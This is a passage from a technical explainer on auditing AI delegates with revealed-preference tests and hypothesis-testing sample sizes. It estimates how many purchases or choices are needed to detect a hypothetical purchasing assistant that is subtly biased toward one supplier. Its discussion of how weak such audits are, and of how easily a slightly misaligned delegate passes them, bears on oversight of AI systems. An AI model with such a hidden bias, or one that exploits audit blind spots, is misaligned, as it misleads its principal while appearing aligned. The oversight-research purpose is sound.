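| Expected utility | 0.768 | −0.559 | 5 | 19 | × 1.47 |

The conversion uses natural logarithms. The paper also fits log n to ε itself, and two least-squares fits to the same results must give the same average log n. These two do so only if the logarithms are natural.

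Utility maximisation is the hardest of the four hypotheses to reject. Detecting an ε of 0.02 takes about 84 budgets even when prices vary wildly, whereas each Spanish household in the previous section supplied only eight observations. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that real data may appear to satisfy GARP partly because the test is weak at detecting small departures. By the same reasoning, laboratory experiments may often reject expected utility because the test detects departures too small to matter.

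The figure of 84 is approximate. At ε = 0.02, the fit to ε itself gives 62 budgets, and a third fit, to 1/ε, gives 111. The estimates differ far more at ε = 0.002, a tenth of the smallest departure simulated. There the fit to ε gives about 67 budgets, the fit that gave 84 gives about 240, and the fit to 1/ε gives about 32 million. An auditor can therefore learn almost nothing from these fits about the sample needed to detect a departure that small.

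Gauthier and colleagues reran the simulation with random measurement error of up to 50% in each quantity. They got similar power curves and concluded that such error is inconsequential for their results. But those curves show only how often the tests rejected irrational buyers. Measurement error can also make a rational buyer appear to violate GARP, so the false rejection rate may no longer be zero, and similar power is reassuring only if that rate stays low.

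### Why the simulation is so much kinder than the bound

For utility maximisation, halving ε multiplies the required sample size by about 1.4 in the simulation and by at least 64 in the bound for four goods. These results are compatible because the bound must be large enough for every smooth rule, including one that behaves irrationally only in the gaps between the sampled budgets, and for every distribution of budgets. The simulation uses one distribution and one family of disturbances, and these disturbances affect choices across the whole range of prices.

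A test can also reject a chooser without determining much of the chooser's rule. The proof requires enough data to determine the whole rule to within ε, but a GARP test needs only one contradiction. Suppose two random budgets produce a contradiction with small probability q. A record of n budgets contains about n²/2 pairs, so the expected number of contradictions is about n²q/2, and the n needed to expect one grows only as 1/√q. If q is proportional to ε, halving ε multiplies the required n by √2, or about 1.41, which is close to the simulated 1.37. This is only a rough explanation, since the pairs overlap and GARP also covers longer cycles.

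Part of the factor of 64 comes from the method of proof. In the pen example, halving the error took twice as many prices. With four prices, each measured relative to income, an evenly spaced grid would need 2⁴ = 16 times as many grid points. The remaining factor of 4 comes from the 1/ε² in the general learning theorem, which is unnecessary in the grid argument when the data contain no errors.

The theorems and the simulation define ε differently. In the theorems, it is the average distance from the chooser's baskets to those of the nearest rational rule, and in the simulation it is the amount of Slutsky asymmetry. The simulated sample sizes therefore aren't directly comparable with those from the formula, even at the same value of ε. The rates at which sample sizes grow as ε shrinks are easier to compare, since halving the asymmetry also halves the distance between the disturbed purchases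 and the original Cobb-Douglas ones.

### Smaller samples for simpler preferences

An analyst who can assume more about the chooser needs far less data. The simplest case is linear utility, in which every unit of a good has a fixed value. A buyer with linear utility buys all the available units of the good with the most value per dollar, then of the next best, until the money runs out.

Zadimoghaddam and Roth's algorithm learns these values by comparing goods in pairs. If a pen costs half as much as a notebook and the buyer takes a larger share of the available pens than of the available notebooks, a pen must be worth at least half a notebook to the buyer. Each such purchase puts a lower or an upper limit on the relative value of a pen. The algorithm can then be wrong about the pair only if a new price ratio falls between the tightest limits so far. After n informative purchases at random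 price ratios, the error falls in proportion to 1/n. The gap between the limits contains about 2% of future ratios after 100 such purchases and about 1% after 200.

Since this method treats every pair of goods separately, its sample size grows roughly as ℓ²/ε. Balcan, Daniely and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences*, reduced this to

n = O( [ℓ × ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)] / ε )

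and proved that no method can do better, apart from the logarithm. They found similar bounds for other standard classes.

| Preferences | Meaning | Budgets needed, leaving out constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Each unit has a fixed value | ℓ/ε |
| CES, with a known parameter | Goods replace one another with a known, constant ease | ℓ/ε |
| Separable and piecewise linear, with known steps | The value of an extra unit falls in up to κ steps | κℓ/ε |
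| Leontief | Goods are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes | A fixed number |

For four goods and δ = 0.1, with the missing constant again set to 1, the linear formula gives about 115 budgets at ε = 0.1 and 2,070 at ε = 0.01. These bounds hold when the budgets arrive at random. For most of these classes, an analyst who can choose each budget based on earlier answers needs fewer.

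Balcan and colleagues define ε differently again, as the probability that the learned rule predicts the wrong basket, meaning one the buyer values less than the correct one. This is much closer to the disagreement rate in the purchasing example than to an average distance between baskets.

Gauthier and colleagues cite these bounds as a way to increase the power of revealed preference tests, but they help with only some hypotheses. Assuming that the delegate has linear utility means assuming that it is rational, which is the hypothesis a GARP test is meant to check. The smaller samples are useful for testing the delegate's values, such as whether it places the same relative value on pens and notebooks as the principal does.

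Balcan and colleagues also allow the buyer to depart from a linear function in a fraction η of decisions. The learned rule's error rate is then at most ε above that of the best linear rule. Their approach also covers goods sold only in whole units and prices with bulk discounts, so it suits purchasing better than the smooth model does.

### Choices between two options

Many AI delegates pick one item from a list rather than divide a budget among goods, so their choices can change abruptly. The purchasing assistant with bias b, for example, takes option B when v is just below −b and option A when v is just above it. Near that threshold, an arbitrarily small improvement in A's price can change the whole purchase. No finite L bounds how fast the assistant's choice changes, so Lemma 1 does not apply to it.

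Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, study choices between two options. They imagine a journal editor who suspects that a theorist has designed a questionnaire that could not refute the theorist's favourite theory. They use the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the number of questions in the longest questionnaire that the theory can explain whatever the answers are. Only a longer questionnaire is guaranteed to have possible answers that would refute the theory.

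The VC dimension is infinite for the theory that people have some complete and transitive ranking. If a questionnaire never uses the same option twice, the answers cannot contain a cycle, even after a million questions. This is a serious problem for an auditor working from ordinary purchasing logs, where exactly the same offer may rarely appear twice. If no offer repeats, the logged choices cannot fail a consistency test unless the auditor assumes something about how different offers relate, such as that a lower price is better.

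Testing more specific theories takes fewer questions. Basu and Echenique consider choosers who bet on uncertain events and care only about the average payoff. If such a chooser assigns ordinary probabilities to 10 possible states, 11 questions are enough to escape the editor's objection. Choquet expected utility, a more flexible theory in which the weights on separate events need not add up, requires more than 250 questions for 10 states and more than 180,000 for 20. Under max–min expected utility, where a chooser judges each bet by the worst of several probability distributions, no number of questions is enough if there are three or more states. An auditor who allows for more kinds of preference therefore has to collect more choices, and may never have enough.

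### Using the theorems in an AI audit

Random sampling is easier with an AI system than with a shopper. A shopper faces whatever prices the shops charge, but an auditor can generate thousands of menus and submit them to a model. However, the theorems define ε over the distribution that supplied the test menus, so a delegate could be within ε of rationality on the auditor's menus and much further away on those it encounters in its job. The guarantee applies to that job only if the auditor samples menus from it.

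The speed limit is harder to establish. Gauthier and colleagues call their theorems "primarily existence results" and warn that L and the distribution of prices may be difficult to determine in practice. Buchanan and Foster found that language models responded smoothly to gradual changes in risk and return, which is somewhat encouraging, but the same models could change their answers when an option moved to another place in the menu. The theorems also assume that the same budget always leads to the same choice, which is not true of a model that samples its answers at random.

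If the assumptions hold, the auditor can learn more from the record than whether the delegate is rational. Gauthier and colleagues prove that any quantity that varies smoothly with the choice rule can be estimated from the same data. The auditor takes any choice rule that fits the data, calculates the quantity from it and adds a margin for the largest difference that an error of ε could make. With n(ε, δ) budgets, the resulting interval contains the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. Their example is the amount that would compensate a buyer for a price change. An auditor could use the same method to estimate how much the delegate would spend with one supplier over a year's range of prices.

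The largest obstacle is the null hypothesis, which in both the simulation and the usual applications of the theorems is that the choices are rational. The delegate that spent 51% on pens would therefore pass however large the sample, even though its purchases at week 1 prices differ from the principal's by 0.2 pens and 0.1 notebooks, a straight-line distance of 0.22.

The proof of Theorem 3.1 does not depend on the class of rules being tested, so the class can contain only the principal's rule. The distance ε then measures misalignment instead of irrationality, and the test rejects as soon as the delegate makes a choice the principal would not have made. Lemma 1 is far too pessimistic for this test. If the auditor knows the principal's rule exactly and neither party's choices vary at random, one purchase is enough to detect the 51% delegate, because that delegate buys the wrong basket every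 time.

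## Comparing the delegate's choices with the principal's

An auditor who knows the principal's rule exactly can catch the 51% delegate from one purchase, but few auditors know the rule that well. More often, the auditor has a record of purchases the principal made before handing over the job, and can check whether one set of preferences could explain both that record and the delegate's.

### Pooling the two records

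The pooled test treats the two records as one buyer's purchases and checks them against GARP. If neither party makes mistakes, a delegate who shares the principal's preferences always passes, because every purchase maximises the same utility function. When each record passes on its own but the pooled record fails, the preferences must differ. A pass means only that some utility function could explain both records.

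In *Revealed Differences*, Castillo and Freer illustrate a failure with one purchase from each of two people. The table adds dollar signs to their figures.

| | Prices of the two goods | Quantities bought | Cost of own basket | Cost of the other person's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | $0.25 and $1 | 1 and 0.75 | $1 | $1 |
| Person 2 | $1 and $0.50 | 2 and 0.5 | $2.25 | $1.375 |

Person 1 could have bought person 2's basket for the same dollar, and so reveals that their own is at least as good. Person 2 could have bought person 1's basket and kept 87.5 cents, and so reveals that they strictly prefer their own. Together the two purchases violate GARP, which a single purchase can never do.

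Economists first used this idea to test whether people in a population share the same tastes. Gross (1995), in *Testing Data for Consistency with Revealed Preference*, estimated the fraction of spending that consumers would be wasting if they all had the same utility function. The estimate rises when more of the observations come from people with different tastes and when those tastes differ more. Gross used a bootstrap to find how large the estimate could be by chance.

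When one utility function cannot explain everyone's choices, people can be sorted into preference types, each with its own utility function. Crawford and Pendakur (2013), in *How many types are there?*, look for the smallest number of types such that the pooled choices within each type are perfectly consistent. Cosaert (2019), in *What Types are There?*, shows that a version of this is a graph-colouring problem. Each person is a dot, and a line joins two dots if the two people's choices together violate WARP. The smallest number of colours needed so that no line joins two dots of the same colour is the smallest number of types that removes every WARP violation. With one principal and one delegate, the answer can only be one or two, so the method is more useful to an auditor who has many delegates to sort.

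Such counts tend to be too low. If one person's budget lies entirely inside another's, their choices cannot clash, however different their tastes. Castillo and Freer showed this with data from 1,182 Dutch adults, each of whom divided 25 budgets between two risky assets. They treated the 29,550 choices as if each came from a different person and applied Crawford and Pendakur's method. The method sorted the choices into only 11 types, even though almost 40% of the adults had a CCEI below 0.9 and so made choices that were inconsistent with one another.

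### Choosers who make mistakes

When a record already violates GARP on its own, the pooled record must fail too, and the failure says nothing about a difference in preferences. Castillo and Freer therefore ask whether pooling makes matters worse. They define two people as "revealed different" when

distance of the pooled record − larger of the two separate distances > ε,

where distance means distance from rationality, such as 1 − CCEI, and ε is now a tolerance that the analyst chooses.

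The tolerance is necessary because adding choices can lower a CCEI but never raise it, so a person's full set of 50 choices will often look less consistent than 25 of them. Without a tolerance, a person could be revealed different from themselves. To find a suitable ε, Castillo and Freer used an earlier experiment in which 93 students and staff at Berkeley each faced 50 budgets. They repeatedly drew 25 of each person's choices and measured how much further the full 50 were from rationality than those 25.

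With ε at zero, the Dutch adults fall into at least 131 types, and the average person is revealed different from 695 others. With ε at the median change in the Berkeley data there are 90 types, and at the 95th percentile there are 35. The Berkeley participants were more consistent than the Dutch adults, so even the 95th-percentile tolerance may count some false differences as real. Still, 25 choices each were enough to separate many pairs of people. People's attitudes to risk vary widely, however, and a nearly aligned delegate is much harder to distinguish from its principal.

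The result also depends on the index. In the two-purchase example, person 2's basket would have cost exactly person 1's dollar, so the CCEI stays at 1 despite the violation, and the two people are not revealed different by that index. Castillo and Freer also use the money pump index, which measures how much a trader could extract from the inconsistent buyers as a share of their spending. Here it is $0.875 out of $3.25, or 27%.

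### Which way the delegate leans

A pooled failure shows that two choosers differ, but not how. An auditor who suspects a bias toward one supplier wants to know whether the delegate likes that supplier's goods *more* than the principal does. *Choice Dominance and Single Crossing Indifference Curves* (Demuynck, Potoms and Rigaux, 2024) provides a test for this when there are two goods. One chooser "choice dominates" another in pens if the first would buy at least as many pens as the second on every budget.

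Suppose the hypothesis is that the delegate choice dominates the principal in pens, meaning it buys at least as many pens as the principal would at the same prices and budget. The delegate spends $10 on 4 pens and 8 notebooks when pens cost 50 cents and notebooks cost $1. The principal spends $10 on 10 pens when pens cost $1 and notebooks cost 50 cents. Under the hypothesis, the delegate would also have bought 10 pens at the principal's prices and budget, since it must buy at least 10 and cannot afford more. But this would contradict its earlier choice, because it bought 4 pens and 8 notebooks when it could have bought 10 pens for $5, and it would now be buying 10 pens when it could buy 4 pens and 8 notebooks for $8. The hypothesis must be false.

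The argument works because pens were relatively cheaper for the delegate. The general condition, which Demuynck and colleagues call X-GARP, rules out a contradiction between the two records whenever the supposed pen-lover's relative price for pens is no higher than the other chooser's. If the two had made each other's purchases, the contradiction would instead count against the hypothesis that the principal likes pens more. Demuynck and colleagues prove that X-GARP, together with GARP for each chooser separately, captures everything that choice dominance implies for a finite record.

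They applied the test to an experiment in which 190 people divided tokens between themselves and a parent in 11 games, and between themselves and a stranger in 11 more. Under the hypothesis that people were keener to keep money when playing with a stranger than with a parent, 74% met both conditions. Only 35% did under the reverse hypothesis. Almost no simulated random choosers met both conditions under either hypothesis.

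Those figures also give a minimum for how often the test detects no difference. X-GARP alone had pass rates of 86% in the expected direction and 38% in the reverse direction. These add up to 124%, so at least 24% of the participants passed in both. For them, no choice involving a parent contradicted any choice involving a stranger, and the pooled comparison found no difference in 22 decisions.

### Measuring a distance

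A yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish a slightly misaligned delegate from a badly misaligned one. *How different are we?* (Surana, 2025) measures how far apart two people's preferences are with the Kemeny distance, the share of pairs of baskets that they rank in opposite orders. If each menu consists of two baskets drawn at random from a fixed set, the Kemeny distance is the disagreement rate d.

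Choices rarely reveal a full ranking, so Surana calculates the smallest and largest distances that the two records allow. In one example, two people have each bought two of four baskets. Their true rankings disagree on four of the six pairs, a distance of 67%, but their purchases show only that the distance is between 17% and 83%.

The limits from real data were almost as far apart. Surana compared 171 single Americans in pairs, using eight observations from each person. Their choices between leisure and consumption were nearly consistent. The lower limit averaged 3.7% and the upper limit 64.2%. For at least half of the pairs the lower limit was zero, so a single ranking could have produced both people's choices. An auditor with eight decisions each from the delegate and the principal could therefore expect to rule out very little.

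Seror (2026) argues in *Measuring Hidden Consumer Heterogeneity with Revealed Preferences* that comparing choosers two at a time misses most of the differences between them. Seror simulated buyers who each split their budget between two goods in fixed shares. When one buyer spent 20% on the first good and another spent 80%, a single choice from each produced a contradiction less than 9% of the time. In scanner data on 480 American households buying from 379 food categories, a month's purchases by one household were compatible with a month's purchases by another 99% of the time.

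Seror's remedy is to bring in everybody else. The method draws a few choices from each person and goes through the population in random order, adding each person to the first group whose pooled choices remain consistent. After many repetitions, the share of draws in which two people land in the same group, π, gives a distance between them:

distance = √(2 × (1 − π)).

Two people whose choices never directly contradict each other can still be placed in different groups, because a third person's choices may complete a cycle with theirs. Among the 480 households, pairs were in the same group only 37% of the time.

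The measure tells types of people apart much better when each person contributes more choices. In a simulation of five types whose spending shares differed by at least 15 points, people of the same type were only 1.07 times as likely to share a group as people of different types when each contributed one choice. With 25 choices each, they were over 500 times as likely. But with one choice each, even people with identical tastes landed in different groups almost half the time, and Seror warns that the distance between any particular pair depends on the grouping rule. The method is better suited to mapping a large population of delegates than to judging a single delegate.

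### A one-point difference in spending

All of these methods can detect a difference only if the two records contradict each other somewhere. Contradictions are rare when the difference is small, as in the earlier example of a principal who spends 50% on pens and a delegate who spends 51%. The figures that follow are calculations for this example.

Suppose first that notebooks always cost $1, the budget is always $10, and only the price of pens varies. When the principal and delegate face different pen prices, the one with the lower price can afford the other's basket, but the other can't afford theirs, because a basket that used up $10 at the lower price costs more at the higher one. If they face the same price, each can exactly afford the other's basket, and the two baskets count as equally good under GARP. *It's complicated* (2026), which compares the preferences of single people and couples,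 likewise notes that two people may be empirically indistinguishable even when they pick different baskets from the same budget. The pooled record therefore never violates GARP, however many decisions it contains, even if the delegate spends 99% of the budget on pens.

A contradiction becomes possible when income varies too. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, write the revealed preference conditions in terms of spending shares and price ratios, which makes the arithmetic short. Divide each price by the buyer's income, and let r be the result for pens on the delegate's budget divided by the result on the principal's. Let s be the same ratio for notebooks. The two baskets contradict each other when each chooser could have afforded the other's basket:

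0.50 × r + 0.50 × s ≤ 1 and 0.51/r + 0.49/s ≤ 1,

with at least one of the inequalities strict. Both can hold only if r/s lies between 1 and 0.51/0.49, or 1.041. The delegate's pens must be dearer relative to notebooks than the principal's were, but by no more than about 4%.

Even then, the incomes must match almost perfectly. Suppose the principal has $10, pens cost 50 cents and notebooks cost $1, and the principal buys 10 pens and 5 notebooks. Later, the delegate chooses when pens cost 51 cents and notebooks still cost $1. If the delegate has less than $10.10, it can't afford the principal's basket, and if it has more than about $10.101, the basket it buys would have cost more than the principal's $10 at the original prices. Their choices contradict each other only if the delegate's income falls between these amounts, a gap of a tenth of a cent, or one part in 10,000 of income. This is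 close to the widest gap that any relative price allows.

The frequency of such coincidences gives a rough estimate of the sample size needed. The range of relative prices that can produce a contradiction is proportional to the difference in spending shares, g (here 0.01), and the range of incomes is proportional to g², so the chance that a randomly chosen pair of purchases contradict each other is proportional to g³. If the price of pens and the income vary independently, each spread evenly in percentage terms over a range whose top is 2.7 times its bottom, that chance is about (8/3) × g³, or 2.7 in a million.

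With n purchases from each side there are n² pairs. If clashes occur independently, an expected total of three gives a 95% chance of at least one. Setting n² × (8/3) × g³ = 3 gives

n ≈ 1.06 × g^(−3/2).

| Difference in spending shares | Relative prices must be within | Incomes must match to within | Purchases needed from each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 22% | 1 in 400 | about 95 |
| 1 point | 4% | 1 in 10,000 | about 1,060 |
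| 0.1 points | 0.4% | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 33,500 |

This is a heuristic, because the pairs share purchases and so are not independent, and the multiplier depends on how prices and incomes vary. If prices and incomes each moved within a range of only 10%, a little over 100 purchases from each side would be enough to detect the one-point difference, because near-matches would be much more common. Crawford and Tian also find that GARP becomes more demanding when relative prices vary less.

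Allowing for small mistakes removes even this much power. Suppose a compromise utility function would lead a buyer to spend 50.5% on pens. Judged by that function, the principal and the delegate each waste only about 0.005% of their budgets, so the CCEI of the pooled record is at least 0.99995 after any number of purchases. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the test would never detect a difference between them. With a tolerance of 0.01, the delegate could spend up to about 64% on pens without detection, and with a tolerance of 0.05, nearly 80%.

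But the auditor needs a tolerance if the delegate's choices vary at random. Suppose an unbiased delegate spends 50% on pens on average, but the share varies from purchase to purchase with a standard deviation of 5 points. The chance of a contradiction depends on the cube of the gap between two baskets, so occasional large gaps cause most of the contradictions. This unbiased delegate would contradict the principal's record about 200 times as often as the delegate that always spends 51%. Adding a one-point bias would raise the number of contradictions by only about 6%.

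X-GARP relies on the same rare pairs, so it needs just as many purchases to find one. It would, however, identify the direction of the bias correctly, because in this example every contradiction arises when the delegate's pens are relatively more expensive, and therefore counts against the hypothesis that the principal likes pens more.

Adding goods usually makes misalignment harder to detect. Crawford and Tian prove that, for a fixed number of observations and under mild conditions on prices, the share of all possible behaviour that violates GARP shrinks exponentially as the number of goods grows. A violation requires at least one basket to be weighted heavily toward goods that are cheap on another budget, and spending spread across many goods seldom is. They also simulated random shoppers with prices as dispersed as those in grocery data from Denver. With ten observations, more than 90%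 of the shoppers passed GARP once there were nine goods, and with 50 observations, 95% passed once there were 20. An office assistant that orders from dozens of product categories could therefore choose almost at random and still appear to agree with its principal.

### What a model of the principal adds

The pooled test is weak because it allows the principal to have any preferences that fit the record. Each further assumption about the principal excludes some of these preferences, and even a small assumption can make the test much stronger.

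One such assumption is that every budget has a single best basket. Surana makes it by using the Strong Axiom of Revealed Preference, which resembles GARP but does not let a buyer be indifferent between two different baskets. An auditor who accepts this assumption can give the delegate one of the principal's old budgets. The 51% delegate buys a slightly different basket, and the records immediately contradict each other. But the test would also reject an aligned delegate if the principal was indifferent between the two baskets or made a mistake when buying.

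A stronger assumption is that the principal spends 50% on pens at all prices and incomes. One exact purchase is then enough, with no need for matching prices or incomes. If the delegate's spending share varies with a standard deviation of 5 points, the auditor can average the shares and compare the result with 50%. To detect an average of 51% with a size of 5% and a power of 95%, the auditor needs

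n = [(1.645 + 1.645) × 5 ÷ 1]² ≈ 270 purchases,

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed quantity exceeds 5% of the time. The rule is to reject the delegate if its average share is above 50.5%. This assumes that the auditor suspects a bias toward pens in particular. Looking for a bias in either direction would take about 325 purchases. Halving the gap quadruples the number, though yes-or-no choices follow a different arithmetic.

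The direct comparison needs about 270 noisy purchases from the delegate, whereas the pooled test needs about 1,060 exact ones from each side. Most of the advantage comes from assuming that the share is constant, and less from knowing that it is 50%. If the auditor had to estimate the principal's share from equally noisy purchases, about 540 from each side would be enough.

The direct comparison can reject a perfectly aligned delegate if the auditor is wrong about how the principal spends. Suppose the principal spends 51% on pens but the auditor has written down 50%. A perfectly aligned delegate also averages 51%, and the auditor rejects it 95% of the time after 270 purchases and almost always after 1,000. The same can happen if the principal spends 50% on pens at ordinary prices but a smaller share when pens are expensive. A faithful delegate would then look biased against pens in any month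 when they were expensive. With error-free choices, the pooled test would clear both of these delegates, because it makes no assumption about what the principal's preferences are.

Auditors can also choose assumptions between these extremes. Crawford and Tian consider separability, which involves checking GARP within each group of goods as well as overall. With 24 goods and ten observations, 99.96% of random records pass GARP. If the goods form six groups of four, at most 7% pass the conditions for weak separability. But a rejection could then mean either that the delegate and the principal want different things or that the grouping is wrong. Checking first that the principal's own record satisfies the grouping helps to distinguish these explanations.

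A wrong assumption can also hide a real difference. Castillo and Freer repeated their analysis with a stricter definition of rationality, which rules out taking a gamble when another affordable one is better by any reasonable standard. The Dutch participants often broke that rule, and adding it reduced the number of types the method could find. This is probably because "revealed different" measures how much less rational the pooled record is than the two separate ones. If a false assumption already makes each person look irrational, pooling their choices has less room to make them look worse.

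## How the count grows as the divergence shrinks

The purchasing assistant picks one of two offers, so each choice carries less detail than a spending share. With a bias of 0.02, it departs from the principal's choice once in 100 decisions, so unlike the 51% delegate, it will rarely be exposed by a single decision. The number of decisions an auditor needs depends on the size of the bias, how noisy the choices are and what the auditor counts. Throughout, the auditor accepts a false-positive rate of 5% and wants a power of 95%.

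### Exact choices

Suppose first that neither party's choices vary at random and that the auditor knows the principal's rule, which is to take option A whenever v is above 0. An aligned assistant never breaks the rule, so the auditor can reject at the first disagreement without ever rejecting an aligned one. A biased assistant gets through one decision without a disagreement with probability 1 − d, and through n independent decisions with probability (1 − d)^n. If δ is the largest chance of missing the bias that the auditor will accept, the auditor needs

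n = ln(δ) ÷ ln(1 − d) ≈ ln(1/δ) ÷ d.

For δ = 5%, ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3, so the count is roughly 3 divided by the disagreement rate d. With b = 0.02, d is 1% and the auditor needs 299 decisions. Halving the bias halves d and doubles the count to 598.

This test has a false-positive rate (size) of zero, so it leaves the 5% allowance unused. The auditor could use the allowance by randomly rejecting one clean record in twenty, but that would lower the count only to 293.

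The count rises if the auditor has to infer the rule from the principal's own purchases. Suppose the auditor can rank menus by v but doesn't know where the principal switches from B to A. The two records then conflict if the assistant took A on one menu and the principal took B on another where A was a better deal than on the first. About 475 exact choices each from the assistant and the principal give a 95% chance of such a pair, and this number also doubles when b halves.

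Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, use the same problem, telling a rate of zero from a small positive rate, to show that the count can depend on which hypothesis is rarer. They require the test to make a tenth as many errors as always guessing the more common kind. Applying this requirement to assistants with d = 1% gives a count of 230 decisions, whether one assistant in 1,000 is biased or one in 100. If only one in 1,000 is aligned, the count is 917, because after 230 decisions with no sign of bias, an assistant is still about 100 times more likely to be biased than aligned.

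### Noisy choices

A language model that samples its answers will not always pick the same option from the same menu, and neither will most people. Suppose the principal chooses A with probability

1 ÷ [1 + exp(−v/0.1)],

which is the logit formula that turns a language model's scores into probabilities, with 0.1 as the noise scale. The principal then takes A half the time when v is 0, 73% of the time when v is 0.1 and 95% of the time when v is 0.3. The biased assistant follows the same formula with v + b in place of v, so with b = 0.02 it takes A 55% of the time when v is 0.

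A single disagreement no longer proves bias, because an aligned assistant also sometimes disagrees with the principal. Each choice only shifts the odds a little. When v is 0, a biased assistant is 1.10 times as likely as an aligned one to take A (55% against 50%) and 0.90 times as likely to take B. Statisticians take the logarithms of these ratios so that they can add the evidence from separate choices. A choice of A adds about 0.095 to the evidence for bias, and a choice of B subtracts about 0.105. Because the biased assistant takes A 55% of the time, its choices add about 0.005 on average.

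This average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In plain words, it is how much evidence one observation provides, on average, for the true explanation over a false one. If q is the biased assistant's probability of choosing an option and p is the aligned one's,

KL = sum over the options of q × ln(q/p).

The divergence is tiny because the positive and negative contributions almost cancel. The size of each contribution is proportional to b, and so is the extra frequency with which the biased assistant produces positive ones, so the average is proportional to b². Averaged over all menus, most of which are too lopsided to reveal much,

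KL ≈ b² ÷ (4 × noise scale) = 0.0004 ÷ 0.4 = 0.001.

A biased assistant's running total therefore rises by 0.001 per decision on average, and an aligned assistant's falls by 0.001. Chance moves the total by much more than that in any single decision, with a standard deviation of about 0.045, but the accumulated effect of chance grows only with the square root of n. To keep both kinds of error at 5%, the auditor needs the average total to be 1.645 standard deviations from zero:

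0.001 × n = 1.645 × 0.045 × √n,

which gives n ≈ 5,400. More generally, n ≈ 5.4 ÷ KL, or about 21.6 × noise scale ÷ b².

| Bias b | Disagreement rate d, exact choices | Decisions needed, exact choices | Decisions needed, noisy choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 2% | 149 | about 1,350 |
| 0.02 | 1% | 299 | about 5,400 |
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 598 | about 21,600 |
| 0.002 | 0.1% | 2,995 | about 541,000 |

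When choices are noisy, halving the bias quadruples the number of decisions needed. Halving the noise scale halves that number, as long as the noise stays well above the bias. Once the noise is much smaller than the bias, choices are nearly exact and the count follows the 1/d law. The figures for noisy choices are averages over menus that an ordinary purchasing job might produce. A menu with v near 0 provides five times the average evidence, so an auditor who can choose the menus needs far fewer decisions.

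These figures assume that the auditor knows the principal's choice probabilities. If the auditor must estimate the principal's indifference point from equally noisy choices, the uncertainty in the comparison doubles, and the auditor needs about 10,800 decisions each from the principal and the delegate.

KL divergence is infinite in the exact case, because the biased assistant sometimes makes a choice that an aligned one never would, so it cannot be used there. The Hellinger divergence works in both cases. It is 1 minus the sum of √(p × q) over the options, averaged over menus, and it runs from 0 for identical choosers to 1 for choosers who never overlap. Pensia and colleagues report the standard result that, when both kinds of error matter equally, the required sample is within a constant factor of 1 divided by the Hellinger divergence. This divergence equals d, or 0.01, in the exact case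 and is about 0.00025 in the noisy case. The reciprocals are 100 and 4,000, and the corresponding counts, 299 and 5,400, are about 3 and 1.35 times as large.

*On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) covers testers who know the two sets of probabilities only roughly, a problem Peter Huber introduced in 1965. The tester has to plan for whichever possible pair would be hardest to tell apart. Suppose the auditor's estimate of the principal's indifference point could be off by 0.005 in either direction. An aligned assistant might then appear to have a bias of 0.005, and an assistant with a true bias of 0.02 might appear to have one of 0.015. The auditor can rely on a gap of only 0.01, which raises the count to 21,600. If the estimate could be off by 0.01, the gap disappears and no number of decisions is enough.

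### Choosing what to count

Counting how often two records disagree hardly works as a way to compare them when choices are noisy. If the same principal answers the same menus twice, the two sets of answers differ 10% of the time. If an assistant with a bias of 0.02 provides the second set instead, they differ about 10.03% of the time.

The rate barely moves because the bias adds some disagreements and removes others. When v is −0.05, the bias raises the chance of a disagreement from 47.0% to 48.2%, since the assistant takes the worse option A more often. When v is +0.05, it lowers the chance from 47.0% to 45.9%, since the assistant now takes the better option more reliably than the principal does. These effects nearly cancel, leaving a change in the rate proportional to b². An auditor needs about 8.8 million decisions to distinguish a rate of 10.03% from 10%, and halving the bias multiplies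 that number by 16.

The count of 5,400 comes from a test based on a signed sum. For each decision, the auditor records 1 for A or 0 for B, subtracts the principal's probability of choosing A, and adds the result to a running total. If that probability is 62%, a choice of A adds 0.38 and a choice of B subtracts 0.62. The average score is zero for an aligned assistant and b/2, or 0.01, for a biased one. After 5,400 decisions, the biased assistant has chosen A about 54 more times than predicted, and the auditor rejects the hypothesis that the assistant is aligned if the excess is above 27. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the most powerful test of a given size compares the likelihoods of the record under the two hypotheses. For a small bias, the signed sum is almost equivalent to that test.

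| What the auditor measures | Aligned assistant | Biased assistant (b = 0.02) | Decisions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements with the principal's own noisy answers | 10.00% | 10.03% | 8.8 million |
| Disagreements with the principal's likelier choice | 6.93% | 6.98% | 2.8 million |
| Share of purchases from the favoured supplier | 50% | 51% | 27,000 |
| Choice minus predicted probability, averaged | 0 | 0.01 | 5,400 |

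Most of the improvement comes from checking specifically for a bias towards the favoured supplier. An auditor who ignored v and just counted how often that supplier won would need five times as many decisions as the best test, but less than a hundredth as many as an auditor who compared every choice with the principal's. The simple count depends on knowing that an aligned assistant would buy from that supplier exactly half the time, which might not be true in a real market.

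Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) give a general way to compare statistics in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, which is about telling whether a language model saw some fraction of a test's questions during training. They define a score's efficacy as the difference between its average on seen and unseen items, divided by its standard deviation on unseen items. The number of items needed is inversely proportional to the square of the efficacy, and no score's efficacy can exceed a limit set by how differently the model behaves on the two kinds of item. The same calculation works for the assistant. The signed score's average shifts by 0.01 and its standard deviation is 0.22, so its efficacy is 0.045, which is the limit in this case. That is about 40 times the disagreement count's efficacy of 0.0011, so the disagreement count needs about 1,600 (40²) times as many decisions.

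The formula relies on totals following a normal distribution, which is doubtful when the count is small. Shihab and colleagues measured efficacy in advance to predict how many items they would need. In all nine cases that passed their validity checks, the prediction failed at the small sample sizes it gave, even though the efficacy had carried over to new data. They fixed this by simulating the actual test. A bias of 0.2 is large enough to cause a similar problem for the assistant. The 1/b² formula gives 54 decisions, but allowing for the biased assistant's greater variability raises the figure to about 65.

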